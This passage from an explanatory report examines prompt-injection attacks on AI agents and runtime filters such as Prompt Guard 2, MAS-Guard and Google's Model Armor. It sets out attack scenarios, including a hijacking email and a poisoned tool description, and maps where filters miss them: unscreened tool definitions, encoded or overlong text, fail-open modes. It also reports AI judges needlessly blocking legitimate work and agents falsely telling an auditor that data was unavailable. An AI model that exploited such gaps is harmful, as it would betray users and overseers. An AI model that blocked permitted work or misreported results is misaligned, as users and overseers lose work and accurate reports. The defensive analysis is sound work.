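Two larger comparisons don't depend on a developer's own report. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one of them, Gray Swan's public competition, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. The competition tested whether attackers could hijack an agent without the user noticing, and every model failed at least once.

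The models faced about 21,000 attacks each on average, so even a model that failed only once in 10,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of failing at least once. The competition shows that none of these models was immune, but their failure rates differed a lot.

*INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 runs that combined 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios. A substantial fraction of the attacks succeeded, and more capable models were not necessarily more resistant. As in MCPTox, models rarely refused outright.

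Adding stricter instructions to the agent's context was the most effective single defence tested in *INFUSE*, but its effect on ordinary work varied between models. Attack success was also associated with the length of a run. *INFUSE* doesn't treat length as a cause, because the experiments didn't vary it on its own. Longer tasks may just be harder, or involve more untrusted text.

### From a laboratory rate to actual losses

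Suppose a laboratory finds that 1% of attempts succeed against a model. It would be a mistake to conclude that 1% of the emails a criminal sends will lead to a theft. A rough estimate of the number of thefts needs several other quantities:

$$\text{expected thefts} = N \times r \times s \times h$$

Here $N$ is the number of malicious emails sent, $r$ is the share that an agent reads, $s$ is the share of those in which the model follows the injection, and $h$ is the share of those that end in theft. If a criminal sends 10,000 emails, agents read 5% of them, models follow the injection in 1% of those, and half of those end in theft, the estimate is 2.5 thefts. These numbers are invented, and changing any of them by a factor of ten changes the estimate by the same factor.

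Laboratory tests mostly measure $s$. They set $r$ to 100%, since there is no point in testing an injection that the model never sees. Anthropic, for example, chose browser scenarios in which the model always encountered the attack. But Maya's assistant would read the competitor's email only if her search returned it.

Scans of the public web can't be used to estimate $r$, because an archive doesn't record which agents visited the pages with injections. The same limit applies to the cryptocurrency scams in Mascellino's report, which work only if an agent visits the page and has the means to pay.

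The value of $h$ also varies. An attack on Maya's assistant could expose a contract or only fetch a file that was already public. All the successful attacks in Anthropic's browser test were in scenarios the company classed as low severity.

Anthropic also notes that real attackers, unlike Shade, typically don't know how the target's system is set up, and that every extra attempt makes them more likely to be detected. Two hundred strange emails in Maya's inbox would probably attract attention. These differences suggest that a laboratory rate based on 200 attempts per scenario overstates the danger to any one company.

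However, an attacker doesn't have to concentrate on one company. He can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, where each recipient sees only one copy, and he may not care which recipient is fooled.

The results for those inboxes wouldn't be independent, because many of the agents would run on the same model. Suppose the average success rate is 0.1%. Every email might have a small chance against every agent, which would produce thefts at a low, steady rate. Or one email in a thousand might work against every agent, and the rest against none. The expected number of thefts is the same, but in the second case there would be none for a long time and then a great many at once. A low average success rate or a year without a theft can't rule out the second case.

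## How a runtime filter detects injected instructions

A runtime filter can reduce the number of attacks that reach the model. It estimates whether a piece of text is an attack, and ordinary software acts on the estimate.

### One email on its way through a filter

Suppose Maya's company puts a filter on everything that her assistant's tools return. She asks for the price comparison again, and the search again returns two emails, one from Harlow and one from the competitor. Each email goes through the same steps:

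1. The harness holds the email back instead of adding it to the context.
2. Software converts the email to plain text, including any passage that was invisible on Maya's screen.
3. If the text is too long for the detector, the software splits it. Prompt Guard 2, a small detector made by Meta, accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so a 2,000-token email needs four segments. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends scanning the segments in parallel.
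4. The detector gives each segment a score, often between 0 for harmless text and 1 for an attack. The highest score can then stand for the whole email.
5. The software compares that score with a threshold.
6. If the score is below the threshold, the email goes into the context. If it is above, the software can pass the email on and log a warning, replace it with a short notice, or block it.

Conversion to text can leave gaps in what a filter screens. For example, one of Google's integrations of its Model Armor filter doesn't screen PDFs or other uploaded files, and Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* tells developers to send documents to Model Armor separately.

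The harness has to hold the email back because an injection that enters the context stays there for every later step. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how timing affects attacks on an undefended agent in AgentDojo. In four-round tasks, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the injection arrived in the first round, 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and never in the fourth. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this, but an early injection has more chances to work.

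A company can try out a filter by only logging its verdicts at first. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) calls this "shadow mode". In this mode, Oracle's MAS-Guard filtering system records what it would have done but lets everything through.

A filter can block legitimate work even when it correctly detects an attack. In one MAS-Guard test, a request to summarise research on quantum computing also contained an attacker's instruction. The filter blocked the whole message, which stopped the attack but left the user without a summary.

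### Where a filter can sit

The same company could check text at five points.

| Position | What the filter checks | What it might stop at Maya's company |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Maya's request | An employee trying to extract the standing instructions |
| Tool definition | Names, descriptions and parameters | An instruction in the currency converter's description |
| Tool call | The chosen tool and its arguments | An email that sends the contract to a stranger |
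| Tool result | Emails, files and error messages | The competitor's email |
| Final answer | The reply to Maya | A link with stolen text in its address |

Products often don't check all of these. Microsoft offers checks on user input, tool calls, tool results and final output for agents built on its Foundry platform, but its list doesn't include tool definitions. The two tool checks are still in preview and do nothing unless a developer configures them. An agent's own settings also completely replace those of the model it uses. A company could therefore have a filter that checks everything Maya types but not the emails her assistant opens.

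Kachuee and colleagues designed MAS-Guard so that it could intercept new tool definitions, but they had not built a detector for them.

A check on tool calls can catch an attack that got past the check on tool results. In MAS-Guard, an LLM judges whether the proposed action fits what the user wants, except for calls to tools the developer has marked as read-only. If the action doesn't fit, the user has to approve it.

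MAS-Guard's check might not protect Maya's contract. Her task also calls for sending an email, and the check evaluates the type of action, not whether the recipient is right. Its prompt leaves out the arguments of the new call. To cover recipients, the company would have to add a policy that forbids messages to anyone the user hasn't named. Another part of MAS-Guard can check that policy.

### Fixed rules, small classifiers and LLM judges

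Detectors differ mainly in how much information they use to reach a verdict.

| | Fixed rules | Small classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it receives | Text or a tool call | A segment of text | Text, the user's request and a description of what counts as an attack |
| Cost of a check | Almost nothing | About a tenth of a second or less | A full LLM run |
| Typical miss | An attack in unfamiliar words | An attack that resembles an ordinary request | An ambiguous case that the judge lets through |
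| Typical false alarm | An article that quotes an attack | Harmless text that resembles known attacks | An ordinary action that the judge misinterprets |

#### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is ordinary code that checks for something specific, such as a known phrase or a web address where none belongs. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises developers to clean and normalise user input in code before it reaches a model. Rules are fast, give the same answer for the same input and make it easy to see why they blocked something. In one test, MAS-Guard's rules stopped a hijacked agent because its outgoing message contained a web address, which the agent's role didn't allow.

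But a request to send a contract can be worded in many ways without breaking any such rule. Kachuee and colleagues found that their rules alone stopped few attacks, because many attacks used permitted tools and ordinary message formats.

#### Prompt Guard 2 and commercial classifiers

A classifier learns from examples instead of following a list of patterns. Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which is tiny compared with an LLM. It doesn't generate text. It computes one raw score for the label "benign", $z_b$, and another for "malicious", $z_m$. Software can convert these into a single number between 0 and 1:

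$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{z_m}}{e^{z_m}+e^{z_b}}$$

In Meta's examples, a greeting scores 0.001 and an explicit demand to ignore earlier instructions scores 1.000.

Meta trained its classifier, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, on harmless web text, ordinary prompts, known attacks and attacks that Meta generated itself. The classifier is meant to label a text "malicious" only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the text is harmful or likely to work. The first version of Prompt Guard also had a label for text that might make a model follow unintended instructions, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful. The competitor's email poses as a routine request from the finance department, so it may not meet the narrower definition.

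The classifier takes 92.4 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. A version with 22 million parameters takes 19.3 milliseconds but does worse in languages other than English. The hosting company Groq charges $0.04 per million tokens for the larger version (Groq's *Prompt Guard 2 86M*), so checking a million tool results of 500 tokens each would cost about $20.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields also belong in this group, since the company's *Content filtering overview* describes its jailbreak detectors as binary classifiers. One shield screens user prompts and another screens documents. The document shield looks for a broader range of commands than Meta's definition covers, such as commands to steal data, defraud the user or spread malware.

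Developers can use Amazon Bedrock Guardrails in much the same way. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a service that returns a score between 0 and 1 and lets the developer decide how to respond. It can run at any point in the loop, including after a tool returns a result. However, AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines every attack it covers as a user prompt, so a company that wants to use the service on emails from strangers should test it on such emails first.

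#### The judge in MAS-Guard

An LLM judge is a general-purpose model prompted to classify text. MAS-Guard uses Gemma-4-26B-A4B, an open-weight Google model with about 300 times as many parameters as Prompt Guard 2, though it uses only some of them for each token.

To check a tool result, the judge receives it with the user's latest message. Following its prompt, the judge decides whether the text works as a live instruction to the assistant, for example by diverting the assistant to a task that nobody authorised. Quoted text, source material and receipts for completed actions don't count. The judge outputs "allow" or "block" with a short reason, and its prompt sets "allow" as the default for uncertain cases.

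Kachuee and colleagues produced the final prompts with an AI agent that repeatedly examined the judge's mistakes, revised the prompt and tested the new version. They withheld the exact wording to make evasion harder, which also makes their results harder to reproduce.

Because the judge is an LLM, the text it examines might influence its verdict. This would do less damage than misleading Maya's assistant, since the judge has no tools and the worst it can do is return a wrong verdict.

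Judges can also misclassify harmless actions as dangerous. In one test, someone asked an agent for the name of the Zodiac killer. AgentDoG, a judge trained to audit agents, classified the necessary web search as unsafe and blocked it, so the agent returned no answer.

### Why most alarms can be false

Attacks make up a very small share of the text that agents process, so a filter can classify almost all text correctly and still raise mostly false alarms.

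Suppose a company's agents process 1,000,000 tool results, of which 100 contain attacks. The filter catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless results.

| | Contains an attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Passed | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.9%, are real attacks. An employee who spent one minute on each alarm would need 168 hours, more than four working weeks, to find them.

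A better filter might catch the same 95% but wrongly flag only 0.1% of harmless results. It would still raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only 8.7% of its alarms would be real. Checking all the alarms would take about 18 hours.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of texts that contain an attack, $t$ is the share of attacks that the filter catches, and $f$ is the share of harmless texts that it flags. For half of the alarms in this example to be real, the filter could flag only about one harmless result in 10,500.

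The answer depends heavily on $\pi$, which varies from place to place. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight in every million web pages. At that rate, the filter with a 1% false positive rate would raise around 1,300 false alarms for each injection it caught. In an inbox under heavy attack, where one email in a hundred contains an injection, nearly half of the same filter's alarms would be real.

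False alarms can also interrupt Maya's work. If the filter scores 20 segments during her task and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 18%. If the chance per segment is 0.1%, the overall chance falls to 2%.

Blocking a message may cause harm that is less obvious than an interrupted task. In one test, a user asked a group of agents to look up some departments in a database and email the list to an auditor. A newer version of AgentDoG blocked the internal message that contained the list. The agents still emailed the auditor, but they wrote that the data was unavailable.

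A common target for filters is a false positive rate of no more than 1%. A filter that just met this limit would still raise nearly 10,000 false alarms in the example above. Kachuee and colleagues set the same limit while revising MAS-Guard's prompts. Within it, they aimed for the highest balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless texts passed. This measure weights the two shares equally, however rare attacks are.

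### What a higher threshold costs

In the example, the false positive rate fell from 1% to 0.1% while the filter still caught 95% of attacks. That takes a better detector. With the same detector, the company can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but this usually lets more attacks through. These invented figures show how that might look for the same million tool results:

| Threshold | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
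|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.90 | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 100 | 33% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 avoids 8,999 false alarms but misses 15 more attacks, so it makes sense only if a missed attack does less harm than about 600 false alarms. Raising it further to 0.99 avoids another 900 false alarms and misses 30 more attacks, or one for every 30 false alarms avoided. A missed attack won't always cause harm, because the model may ignore the injection.

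A detector's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will work at a strict threshold. In Meta's English-language test, the first version of Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987, meaning that a randomly chosen attack would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless text 98.7% of the time. Yet when Meta set the threshold so that only 1% of harmless texts triggered an alarm, this version caught just 21.2% of the attacks. Enough harmless texts had very high scores that the threshold had to be set above the scores of most attacks.

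Version 2 caught 97.5% of direct jailbreaks at the same limit. Meta credits a change in training that penalised the classifier for extreme raw scores on harmless text. Because Meta tested direct jailbreaks, Maya's company shouldn't expect the same result for injections in emails.

A company can set several thresholds, each with its own response. AWS suggests using scores to decide whether to block text, try again or ask a person to review it. Maya's company could log an email that scores 0.6, ask her about one that scores 0.9, and block one that scores 0.99.

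Some products are less flexible. Microsoft suggests dealing with false positives by recording detections without blocking the text, but its agent guardrails can only record and block. It also suggests exempting trusted sources from the document check, which would be risky for Maya's company files because suppliers and job applicants wrote some of them.

### The same sentence in two tasks

Sometimes no threshold works because, as with the IT ticket, the text alone doesn't show whether an instruction is legitimate. If Harlow writes "Please send the signed contract to our accounts office", the assistant should do so when Maya has asked it to handle Harlow's requests, but not when she has only asked for a price comparison. A detector that receives only the email will give it the same score in both cases, so any threshold will give the wrong result in one of them.

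Prompt Guard 2 partly avoids this problem by looking only for explicit attempts to override instructions. AWS describes a similar problem with text that assigns a role to the model, since an operator's instruction to be a helpful banking assistant looks much like a user's attempt to turn the model into a chemistry expert. Developers who call a model through certain Bedrock functions therefore have to tag the user's text so that the filter checks only that part. Without the tags, the filter doesn't check for prompt attacks at all.

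MAS-Guard's judge can tell the two Harlow cases apart because it gets Maya's request along with the email. But it gets only her latest message, so if she explained the task earlier and then typed "yes, go ahead", the judge may not have the information it needs.

Other cases depend on an organisation's rules. In one of Kachuee and colleagues' tests, an attacker who claimed to be an e-learning director turned a task about one student's quiz into a request for every student's records. MAS-Guard's injection and tool-call checks let this through. Another LLM check compared the request with a written description of what the agent was allowed to do and blocked it.

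These descriptions, called Agent Charters, need a lot of information about the application. The researchers had an AI system draft them from each benchmark's documentation and sample cases. For one privacy benchmark, they filled in the permitted and forbidden data separately for every test case. A real company would have to write its own charters and keep them up to date. Even with a detailed charter, the check can still make mistakes. In a harmless case from the privacy benchmark, it blocked a request for a document that contained only permitted data.

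### When the filter itself fails

A filter can crash, respond too slowly or lose its connection. The company has to decide beforehand whether text should then go through unchecked (failing open) or be blocked (failing closed).

Several large systems fail open. If Microsoft's content filter is down or too slow, the request goes ahead without it, and Microsoft advises developers to look for an error message in the response. Google Cloud skips Model Armor in its Gemini integration when the filter is unreachable or has an internal error, though some configuration mistakes, such as a missing template, stop the request. In the tests, MAS-Guard waited up to 45 seconds, then recorded the timeout and let the text through, although it normally isolated messages from agents it couldn't identify.

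cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* takes the opposite approach. It describes a plugin for AIRS, a scanning service, that fails closed by default, which gives better security but makes the agent less available.

In the earlier example of a million tool results, if the filter is down for 0.1% of them, failing open lets about 1,000 through unchecked. Those results would contain an average of 0.1 attacks, compared with the five that the filter misses when it is working normally. Failing closed would prevent those 0.1 attacks but interrupt work about 1,000 times.

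This assumes that outages are short and unrelated to attacks. If nobody notices the filter is down, it could stay off for weeks, so a filter that fails open should also alert someone.

The company could also choose a different response to a filter outage for each tool. Maya's assistant could keep searching and summarising while the harness holds every outgoing email until the filter has checked the text the assistant used to write it.

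## Google's Model Armor: what it checks and what it does not

Maya's company could buy a filter instead of building one. One option is Model Armor, which Google Cloud launched in February 2025. It screens the text inputs and outputs of language models, including those made by other companies or run on other clouds. Google Cloud's document *Model Armor* describes a combination of fixed rules, machine-learning models and "AI reasoning models". These sound like the rules, classifiers and LLM judges described earlier, but Google doesn't specify which of them look for injections.

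Google charges $0.10 per million tokens for Model Armor after the first two million each month, which are free. Checking a million tool results of 500 tokens each would cost about $50, compared with $20 for Prompt Guard 2 on Groq. Model Armor can run several other filters on the same text for that price.

### Templates and verdicts

A developer starts by creating a template, which is a saved set of filters and thresholds. One filter screens for prompt injections and jailbreaks. The others screen for hateful, harassing, sexual or dangerous content, child sexual abuse material, sensitive data such as card numbers, and malicious web addresses.

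Model Armor checks for prompt injections and jailbreaks with one filter and returns one result for both, so a positive result doesn't show which of the two the filter found. A company also can't tell whether the filter detects both equally well.

When an application calls Model Armor directly, a check has four steps:

1. The application sends Model Armor a piece of text and the name of a template.
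2. Model Armor runs the template's filters on the text.
3. It returns a result for each filter and an overall result, which is either "match found" or "no match found".
4. The application decides what to do with the text.

In this arrangement, Model Armor inspects text and leaves any blocking to the service that called it. Each template has one of two enforcement types. With "inspect only", Model Armor records violations in Google's logging service and the text goes ahead. With "inspect and block", despite its name, Model Armor also returns a verdict to block the text, but the calling service is responsible for stopping it, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. If the developers of Maya's assistant forget to write that part, the competitor's email will reach the model even if Model Armor correctly returns a verdict to block it.

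The software that connects an application to Model Armor can also override its verdict. LangChain's Model Armor connector has a setting called `fail_open`. If a developer turns it on, the connector only logs a warning when Model Armor flags a prompt, and the prompt continues to the model. Despite the setting's name, this happens even when Model Armor is working.

Google recommends starting with "inspect only" to find out how much a template would block. This works only if the company has turned on Cloud Logging; otherwise, the text goes through and nobody learns what the filters found. Model Armor discards each text after checking it, but the logs can include parts of it, so a company that logs Maya's email should decide who may read those logs.

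An application that calls Model Armor directly can submit text as a user's prompt or as a model's response. Google describes no separate method for tool results, so a developer who wants to check Harlow's email would probably have to submit it as a prompt, as though Maya had typed it. Microsoft's Prompt Shields have one check for prompts and another for documents. It's unclear how much this difference affects detection, but Google announced a separate improvement for emails and documents in October 2026.

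### Google's advice on thresholds

The injection filter has three settings, each named for the minimum confidence level needed to flag text as an attack, so the lowest setting is the strictest. "High" flags only text that is very likely to be an attack, "Medium and above" flags more, and "Low and above" flags anything with even a slight sign of one.

Google's recommendations for this filter conflict. The overview says "Low and above" may suit injection detection, where missing an attack may be worse than raising false alarms, but then advises companies to start with "High" or "Medium and above" to keep false alarms down. The overview's sample configuration uses medium for most applications and high for Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies.

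An earlier edition of Google Cloud's *Create and manage templates* recommended "Low and above" for stricter detection and used it in the sample commands. The current edition recommends "High" and uses that in its sample commands. A company that copied the older sample may still have the strictest setting without having chosen it.

There is a reasonable case for each setting. A missed attack could lose Maya's company a contract. But because attacks are rare, most alarms are likely to be false, and staff who see hundreds of false alarms will soon want the filter switched off. Google's change of advice suggests that false alarms were the more common complaint, and many of its release notes since then mention reducing them.

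To choose the right setting, a company would need to know the detection rate and false positive rate at each one. Google describes the false positive risk only as "very low", "moderate" or "high", so the company has to measure both rates by running the filter on its own email.

An application may not have to respond to every match in the same way, though. In an example in Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses*, the injection filter's result includes the match's confidence level. An application that calls Model Armor directly could set the threshold to "Low and above", log a low-confidence match, ask Maya about a medium one and block a high one.

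Since September 2026, companies have also been able to reduce false alarms with exclusion rules, which Google still offers only as a preview. These rules list words, phrases or text patterns that the filter should not count as a match. A computer security training firm, for example, might need them for its course material. Each rule also creates a deliberate gap in the filter, so someone should review it as carefully as a change of threshold.

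### Floor settings

Large companies have many projects and templates, so Google also offers floor settings. According to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, these can set a minimum level of protection that every new template must meet. They can also apply filters directly to Gemini models and Google's own MCP servers, without a template.

Despite the name, individual projects can go below the floor settings of the folder or organisation above them, because a project's settings take precedence when the two conflict. A project's administrator can replace the inherited floor settings with custom ones or disable them altogether.

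For example, the security team at Maya's company might require injection detection across the whole organisation. The team that runs her assistant could then turn it off for their own project, perhaps because of false alarms. In October 2026 Google introduced organisation policies that can require every new or updated template to include particular filters, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. This fixes the problem for templates, but the announcement doesn't mention floor settings, which the MCP integration uses.

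### One email through Google's MCP servers

Suppose Maya's company keeps its mail in Gmail and its contracts in Google Drive, and connects her assistant to both through Google's MCP servers. Model Armor can screen traffic for these two servers and for more than 50 other Google products (Google Cloud publishes the list). The integration began as a preview in December 2025, and Google's guide to floor settings still labels it a preview.

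Once the company has turned on the integration and the injection filter in its floor settings, the price comparison runs like this:

1. The assistant's client asks the Gmail server for its tools. The definitions go into the context without a check.
2. The model outputs a call to search for "Harlow quote". Model Armor checks the request, including the search words.
3. The server finds Harlow's email and the competitor's. Model Armor checks the response before the assistant receives it.
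4. If the filter flags the competitor's passage, the assistant gets an error or an empty response. Harlow's real quote is probably lost too, because it was in the same response.
5. If the filter misses the passage, both emails enter the context. Should the model then request an email to the competitor through a covered server, Model Armor will check that request as well.

The last check may not stop this request, which contains only an address and a contract. The injection filter screens for text meant to manipulate a model, and the request has none. The competitor's address isn't a malicious link either. The sensitive-data filter might help, but its basic version detects only card numbers, financial account numbers, two kinds of US identification number and Google Cloud credentials. The company could define its own kinds of sensitive data in the advanced version, if it can describe a confidential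 contract precisely enough.

Google Cloud specifies which MCP messages Model Armor screens:

| MCP message | What it contains | Screened? |
|---|---|---|
| `tools/call` | A tool's arguments, and then its result | Yes |
| `prompts/get` | A ready-made prompt that a server offers | Yes |
| Tool execution errors | An explanation of why a tool could not do its job | Yes |
| `tools/list` | Tool definitions | No |
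| `resources/*` | Files and other data that a server offers separately from its tools | No |
| `notifications/*` | Notices, for instance that the list of tools has changed | No |
| Protocol errors | An explanation of why a request was faulty | No |

Screening tool execution errors is sensible. Kosman's calculator delivered its malicious instruction in an error message, and Google gives this kind of attack as the reason for the check. The filter could still miss the instruction, but it does examine the text.

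The gap for resources could matter as much as the gap for tool definitions. An MCP server can deliver a document either as the result of a tool call or as a resource. Model Armor checks the document only when it comes from a tool call, even though the same text may enter the model's context either way.

Google also lists "Streamable HTTP/SSE for MCP" among the traffic that passes without a check. Streamable HTTP is a standard way for agents to communicate with remote MCP servers, so taken literally, this would exempt much of what the integration is supposed to screen. Google may mean only results that arrive as a continuous stream, but it doesn't explain. A company would need to test the servers it uses to find out which traffic is checked.

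#### The filters in Google's sample command

Developers often copy a vendor's sample command and change only the project's name. Google's sample for the MCP integration turns on blocking, logging and two filters, one for malicious web addresses and one for dangerous content, meaning text that promotes harmful goods or activities. The command does not turn on the injection filter.

A company that copied the command would have no injection detection on its MCP traffic unless an earlier floor setting had turned that filter on. The competitor's email would probably pass, because it contains no malicious link and nothing dangerous in this sense.

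The company might not notice the gap, because Google's suggested test checks a different filter. Google tells developers to put the address of a harmless phishing test page in a tool call and confirm that Model Armor blocks it. The test would succeed, and the log would show a detection. Someone would have to try a test injection or read the settings to find the gap.

Google presents the MCP integration as a way to reduce the risk of prompt injection, so it's odd that the example command leaves out the injection filter, the one filter designed for that purpose. Google's sample commands for templates do turn it on.

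### Poisoned tool descriptions and Agent Gateway

The missing check on tool definitions is a fairly small risk for Google's own servers, because Google writes those definitions and someone who could change them would probably have easier ways to do harm. The risk is greater with the free currency converter, whose developer nobody at Maya's company knows. The MCP integration doesn't cover the converter because it isn't a Google server.

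For outside servers, Google offers Agent Gateway, a checkpoint for traffic between a company's agents and everything else. Google made the Model Armor integration with Agent Gateway generally available on 24 June 2026, after two months as a preview. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway* distinguishes between traffic from users to the agent and traffic from the agent to outside systems.

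When the assistant calls the converter, the gateway intercepts the request and sends it to Model Armor. If the verdict is to block, the gateway ends the connection. Otherwise it lets the request through and has Model Armor check the converter's answer the same way. The company doesn't have to write any blocking code here, because the gateway is the service that calls Model Armor.

However, the gateway has the same gaps for MCP. Google Cloud lists the same screened and unscreened messages, so tool definitions and resources pass without a check here too. Suppose the converter's developer adds an instruction to copy outgoing mail to a different address:

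- The new description passes through the gateway unchecked and enters the assistant's context.
- The model may follow it the next time Maya writes to Tom.
- If the mail tool's traffic also goes through the gateway, Model Armor checks the resulting call. It finds an ordinary address and an ordinary message.

Model Armor would therefore screen the effects of the poisoned description but not the description itself. A company that uses Agent Gateway needs measures aimed at tools, such as pinning definitions and reviewing changes, just as much as one that doesn't.

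The gap doesn't seem technically necessary. In A2A, a protocol that agents use to communicate with each other, each agent publishes an "Agent Card" that describes what it can do. Model Armor screens these cards at the gateway for version 1 of the protocol. An Agent Card has much the same purpose as a tool definition, and Google doesn't explain why it screens only the card.

A company could fill the gap by sending each tool definition to Model Armor as ordinary text before approving the tool. Google doesn't describe this use or report how well the filter handles tool definitions. Legitimate definitions are full of instructions to the model, so false alarms seem likely, but a person would have to review them only when a tool is new or has changed.

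Agent Gateway sends only supported types of messages to Model Armor and lets the rest through unchecked. It screens user requests only for agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit, and only when they are called by one particular method. It doesn't send LangChain agents' traffic to Model Armor at all. For requests to outside models, it supports the format that OpenAI uses, but not when the model streams its answer.

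The gateway can also redact a message instead of blocking it. If the message violates only the sensitive-data rules, Model Armor can remove the sensitive text, such as a phone number, and let the rest through. If another filter also finds a violation, Model Armor blocks the whole message. A redacted answer is more useful to Maya than no answer, but Google offers no similar way to remove an injected passage from an email and keep the rest.

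### Context, encoding, formats and regions

#### No conversation history

Model Armor screens each text separately and does not keep track of a conversation. Google tells developers of chat applications to submit only the user's latest message, without earlier messages or the operator's standing instructions.

This keeps the check simple, but it means Model Armor can't compare an email with what Maya asked for, so it can't determine whether she wants the assistant to act on Harlow's request for the signed contract. A developer could add her request to the text, but that would go against Google's advice, and the filter might then react to her words instead of Harlow's.

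#### Encoded text

Model Armor doesn't decode text before checking it. Google says this applies to encrypted text and to Base64, hexadecimal and URL encoding, which are common ways to write data as plain letters, digits and symbols. Legitimate software routinely uses these formats; email programs, for example, encode attachments in Base64. An application should therefore convert such content to readable text before sending it to Model Armor, or treat it as unchecked.

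#### Documents and images

Model Armor can screen the text of PDFs, plain text files, and Word, PowerPoint and Excel documents when an application calls it directly. It doesn't examine images inside those files. A scanned contract is often a PDF that contains only images, so Model Armor may find no text in it, while a model that can process images might read the whole page.

Google added screening of standalone images in June 2026, as a preview. The images must be JPEG, PNG or BMP files of at most 4 MB, and an application can send only one at a time, without text. Model Armor skips documents larger than 4 MB and does not screen audio or video.

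Model Armor's integrations can do less than the service itself. Agent Gateway, for example, can't screen any uploaded documents, so an application that handles them has to send them to Model Armor separately.

#### Regions and languages

Coverage also depends on where a company processes its data, because some filters are unavailable in some regions when data must stay within one country. Under that restriction, only the sensitive-data filter is available in Seoul, according to Google Cloud's *Feature availability for templates by region*, so a company that keeps its data there would have no injection detection. It can get the missing filters by letting Google process the data elsewhere, if the law and its customers permit that.

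Google's MCP servers differ in how they handle requests from places Model Armor doesn't support. The Gmail and Drive servers always use Model Armor when a company has enabled it, even if that means sending text to another jurisdiction. The Unified Maintenance server may skip the check, and Google warns that no error or log entry appears when this happens. Few companies would be harmed by a skipped check on that server, but a company couldn't tell from its logs whether the check was skipped or had nothing to report.

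Multi-language detection is a separate setting that developers have to turn on. In June 2025 Google listed nine languages in which it had tested the injection filter, including English, Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese, and warned that results in others might vary. The setting isn't available in every region, so a company that keeps its data in Japan, for instance, can't use it.

### Texts over the token limit

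For most of its history, Model Armor's injection filter could handle only fairly short texts. Google has since raised the limit a lot and changed what happens to text that exceeds it.

| Date | Limit of the injection filter | Approximate length in English | Result for longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 characters, a long email | Less accurate detection, with no error |
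| July 2025 | 10,000 tokens | 40,000 characters, a short contract | "Skipped", unless the filter finds an attack |
| August 2026 | 65,536 tokens | 262,000 characters, a short book | "Skipped", unless the filter finds an attack |

The first arrangement was the most dangerous for an unsuspecting developer. Google Cloud acknowledged in mid-2025 that detection became less accurate beyond the limit and that Model Armor returned no error, so an application could receive a normal-looking result for a document that the filter had not checked properly.

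Since July 2025, the filter has returned a separate result, "execution skipped", when it finds nothing in an overlong text, and it gives the limit as the reason. If it finds an attack, it returns "match found", even for an overlong text. It returns "no match found" only when it finds nothing in a text within the limit. Google doesn't specify how much of an overlong text the filter examines before it returns "execution skipped".

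"Skipped" therefore means that nobody knows whether the text is safe. A program can easily misread it, because the overall result has no such category. A shortened response might look like this:

```json
{
  "filterMatchState": "NO_MATCH_FOUND",
  "invocationResult": "PARTIAL",
  "filterResults": {
    "pi_and_jailbreak": {
      "piAndJailbreakFilterResult": {
        "executionState": "EXECUTION_SKIPPED"
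      }
    }
  }
}
```

An application that reads only the first line will treat the text as clean, even though the second line shows that something went wrong. Google Cloud uses "partial" to mean that some filters failed or did not run, and "failure" to mean that none ran successfully. A careful developer would check this field every time and hold back any text that the injection filter had skipped.

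If a request is too long and the filter has found nothing, Agent Gateway lets the request through and logs the skipped check. The gateway is failing open, but because of an ordinary long document rather than an outage. Google mentions long agent histories and large collections of retrieved documents as typical cases.

The current limit should rarely affect Maya, because her two emails and the contract would fit easily. It could affect an agent that reads a whole case file in one call, or whose mail tool returns fifty long threads at once. Google recommends splitting long texts into smaller pieces or using real-time streaming, in which Model Armor checks each piece as it arrives, with no overall limit. A filter that checks pieces separately may miss an instruction that makes sense only when read with an earlier piece, and Google doesn't discuss how well streaming handles this.

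### Filter versions and claims of improvement

Google has upgraded the injection filter repeatedly since launch, and in May 2026 it began to let customers choose between numbered versions. Google Cloud's *Set the filter version* gives their status:

| Version | Released | Status |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | January 2025 | Being phased out in most regions, retires on 17 December 2026 |
| v2 | June 2025 | Being phased out, retires on 17 December 2026 |
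| v3 | May 2026 | Stable, the default |
| v4 | September 2026 | Latest |

Until v3, the version a company got depended largely on its region. Most American and Asian regions had v1, while most European regions and one American region had v2, so two offices of the same company could get different verdicts on the same email.

A template can name a fixed version or follow the current "stable" or "latest" one. Templates that followed the stable version moved automatically from v1 or v2 to v3 in September 2026. Most customers probably want this, since attacks change. But the same email might pass before an update and trigger an alarm after it, so a company that has tuned its thresholds carefully should test a new version before adopting it.

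Model Armor's behaviour may change even within a single version. Google upgraded v3's filters for hateful and dangerous content in July 2026, two months after releasing v3 and before declaring it stable.

#### Better detection for emails and documents

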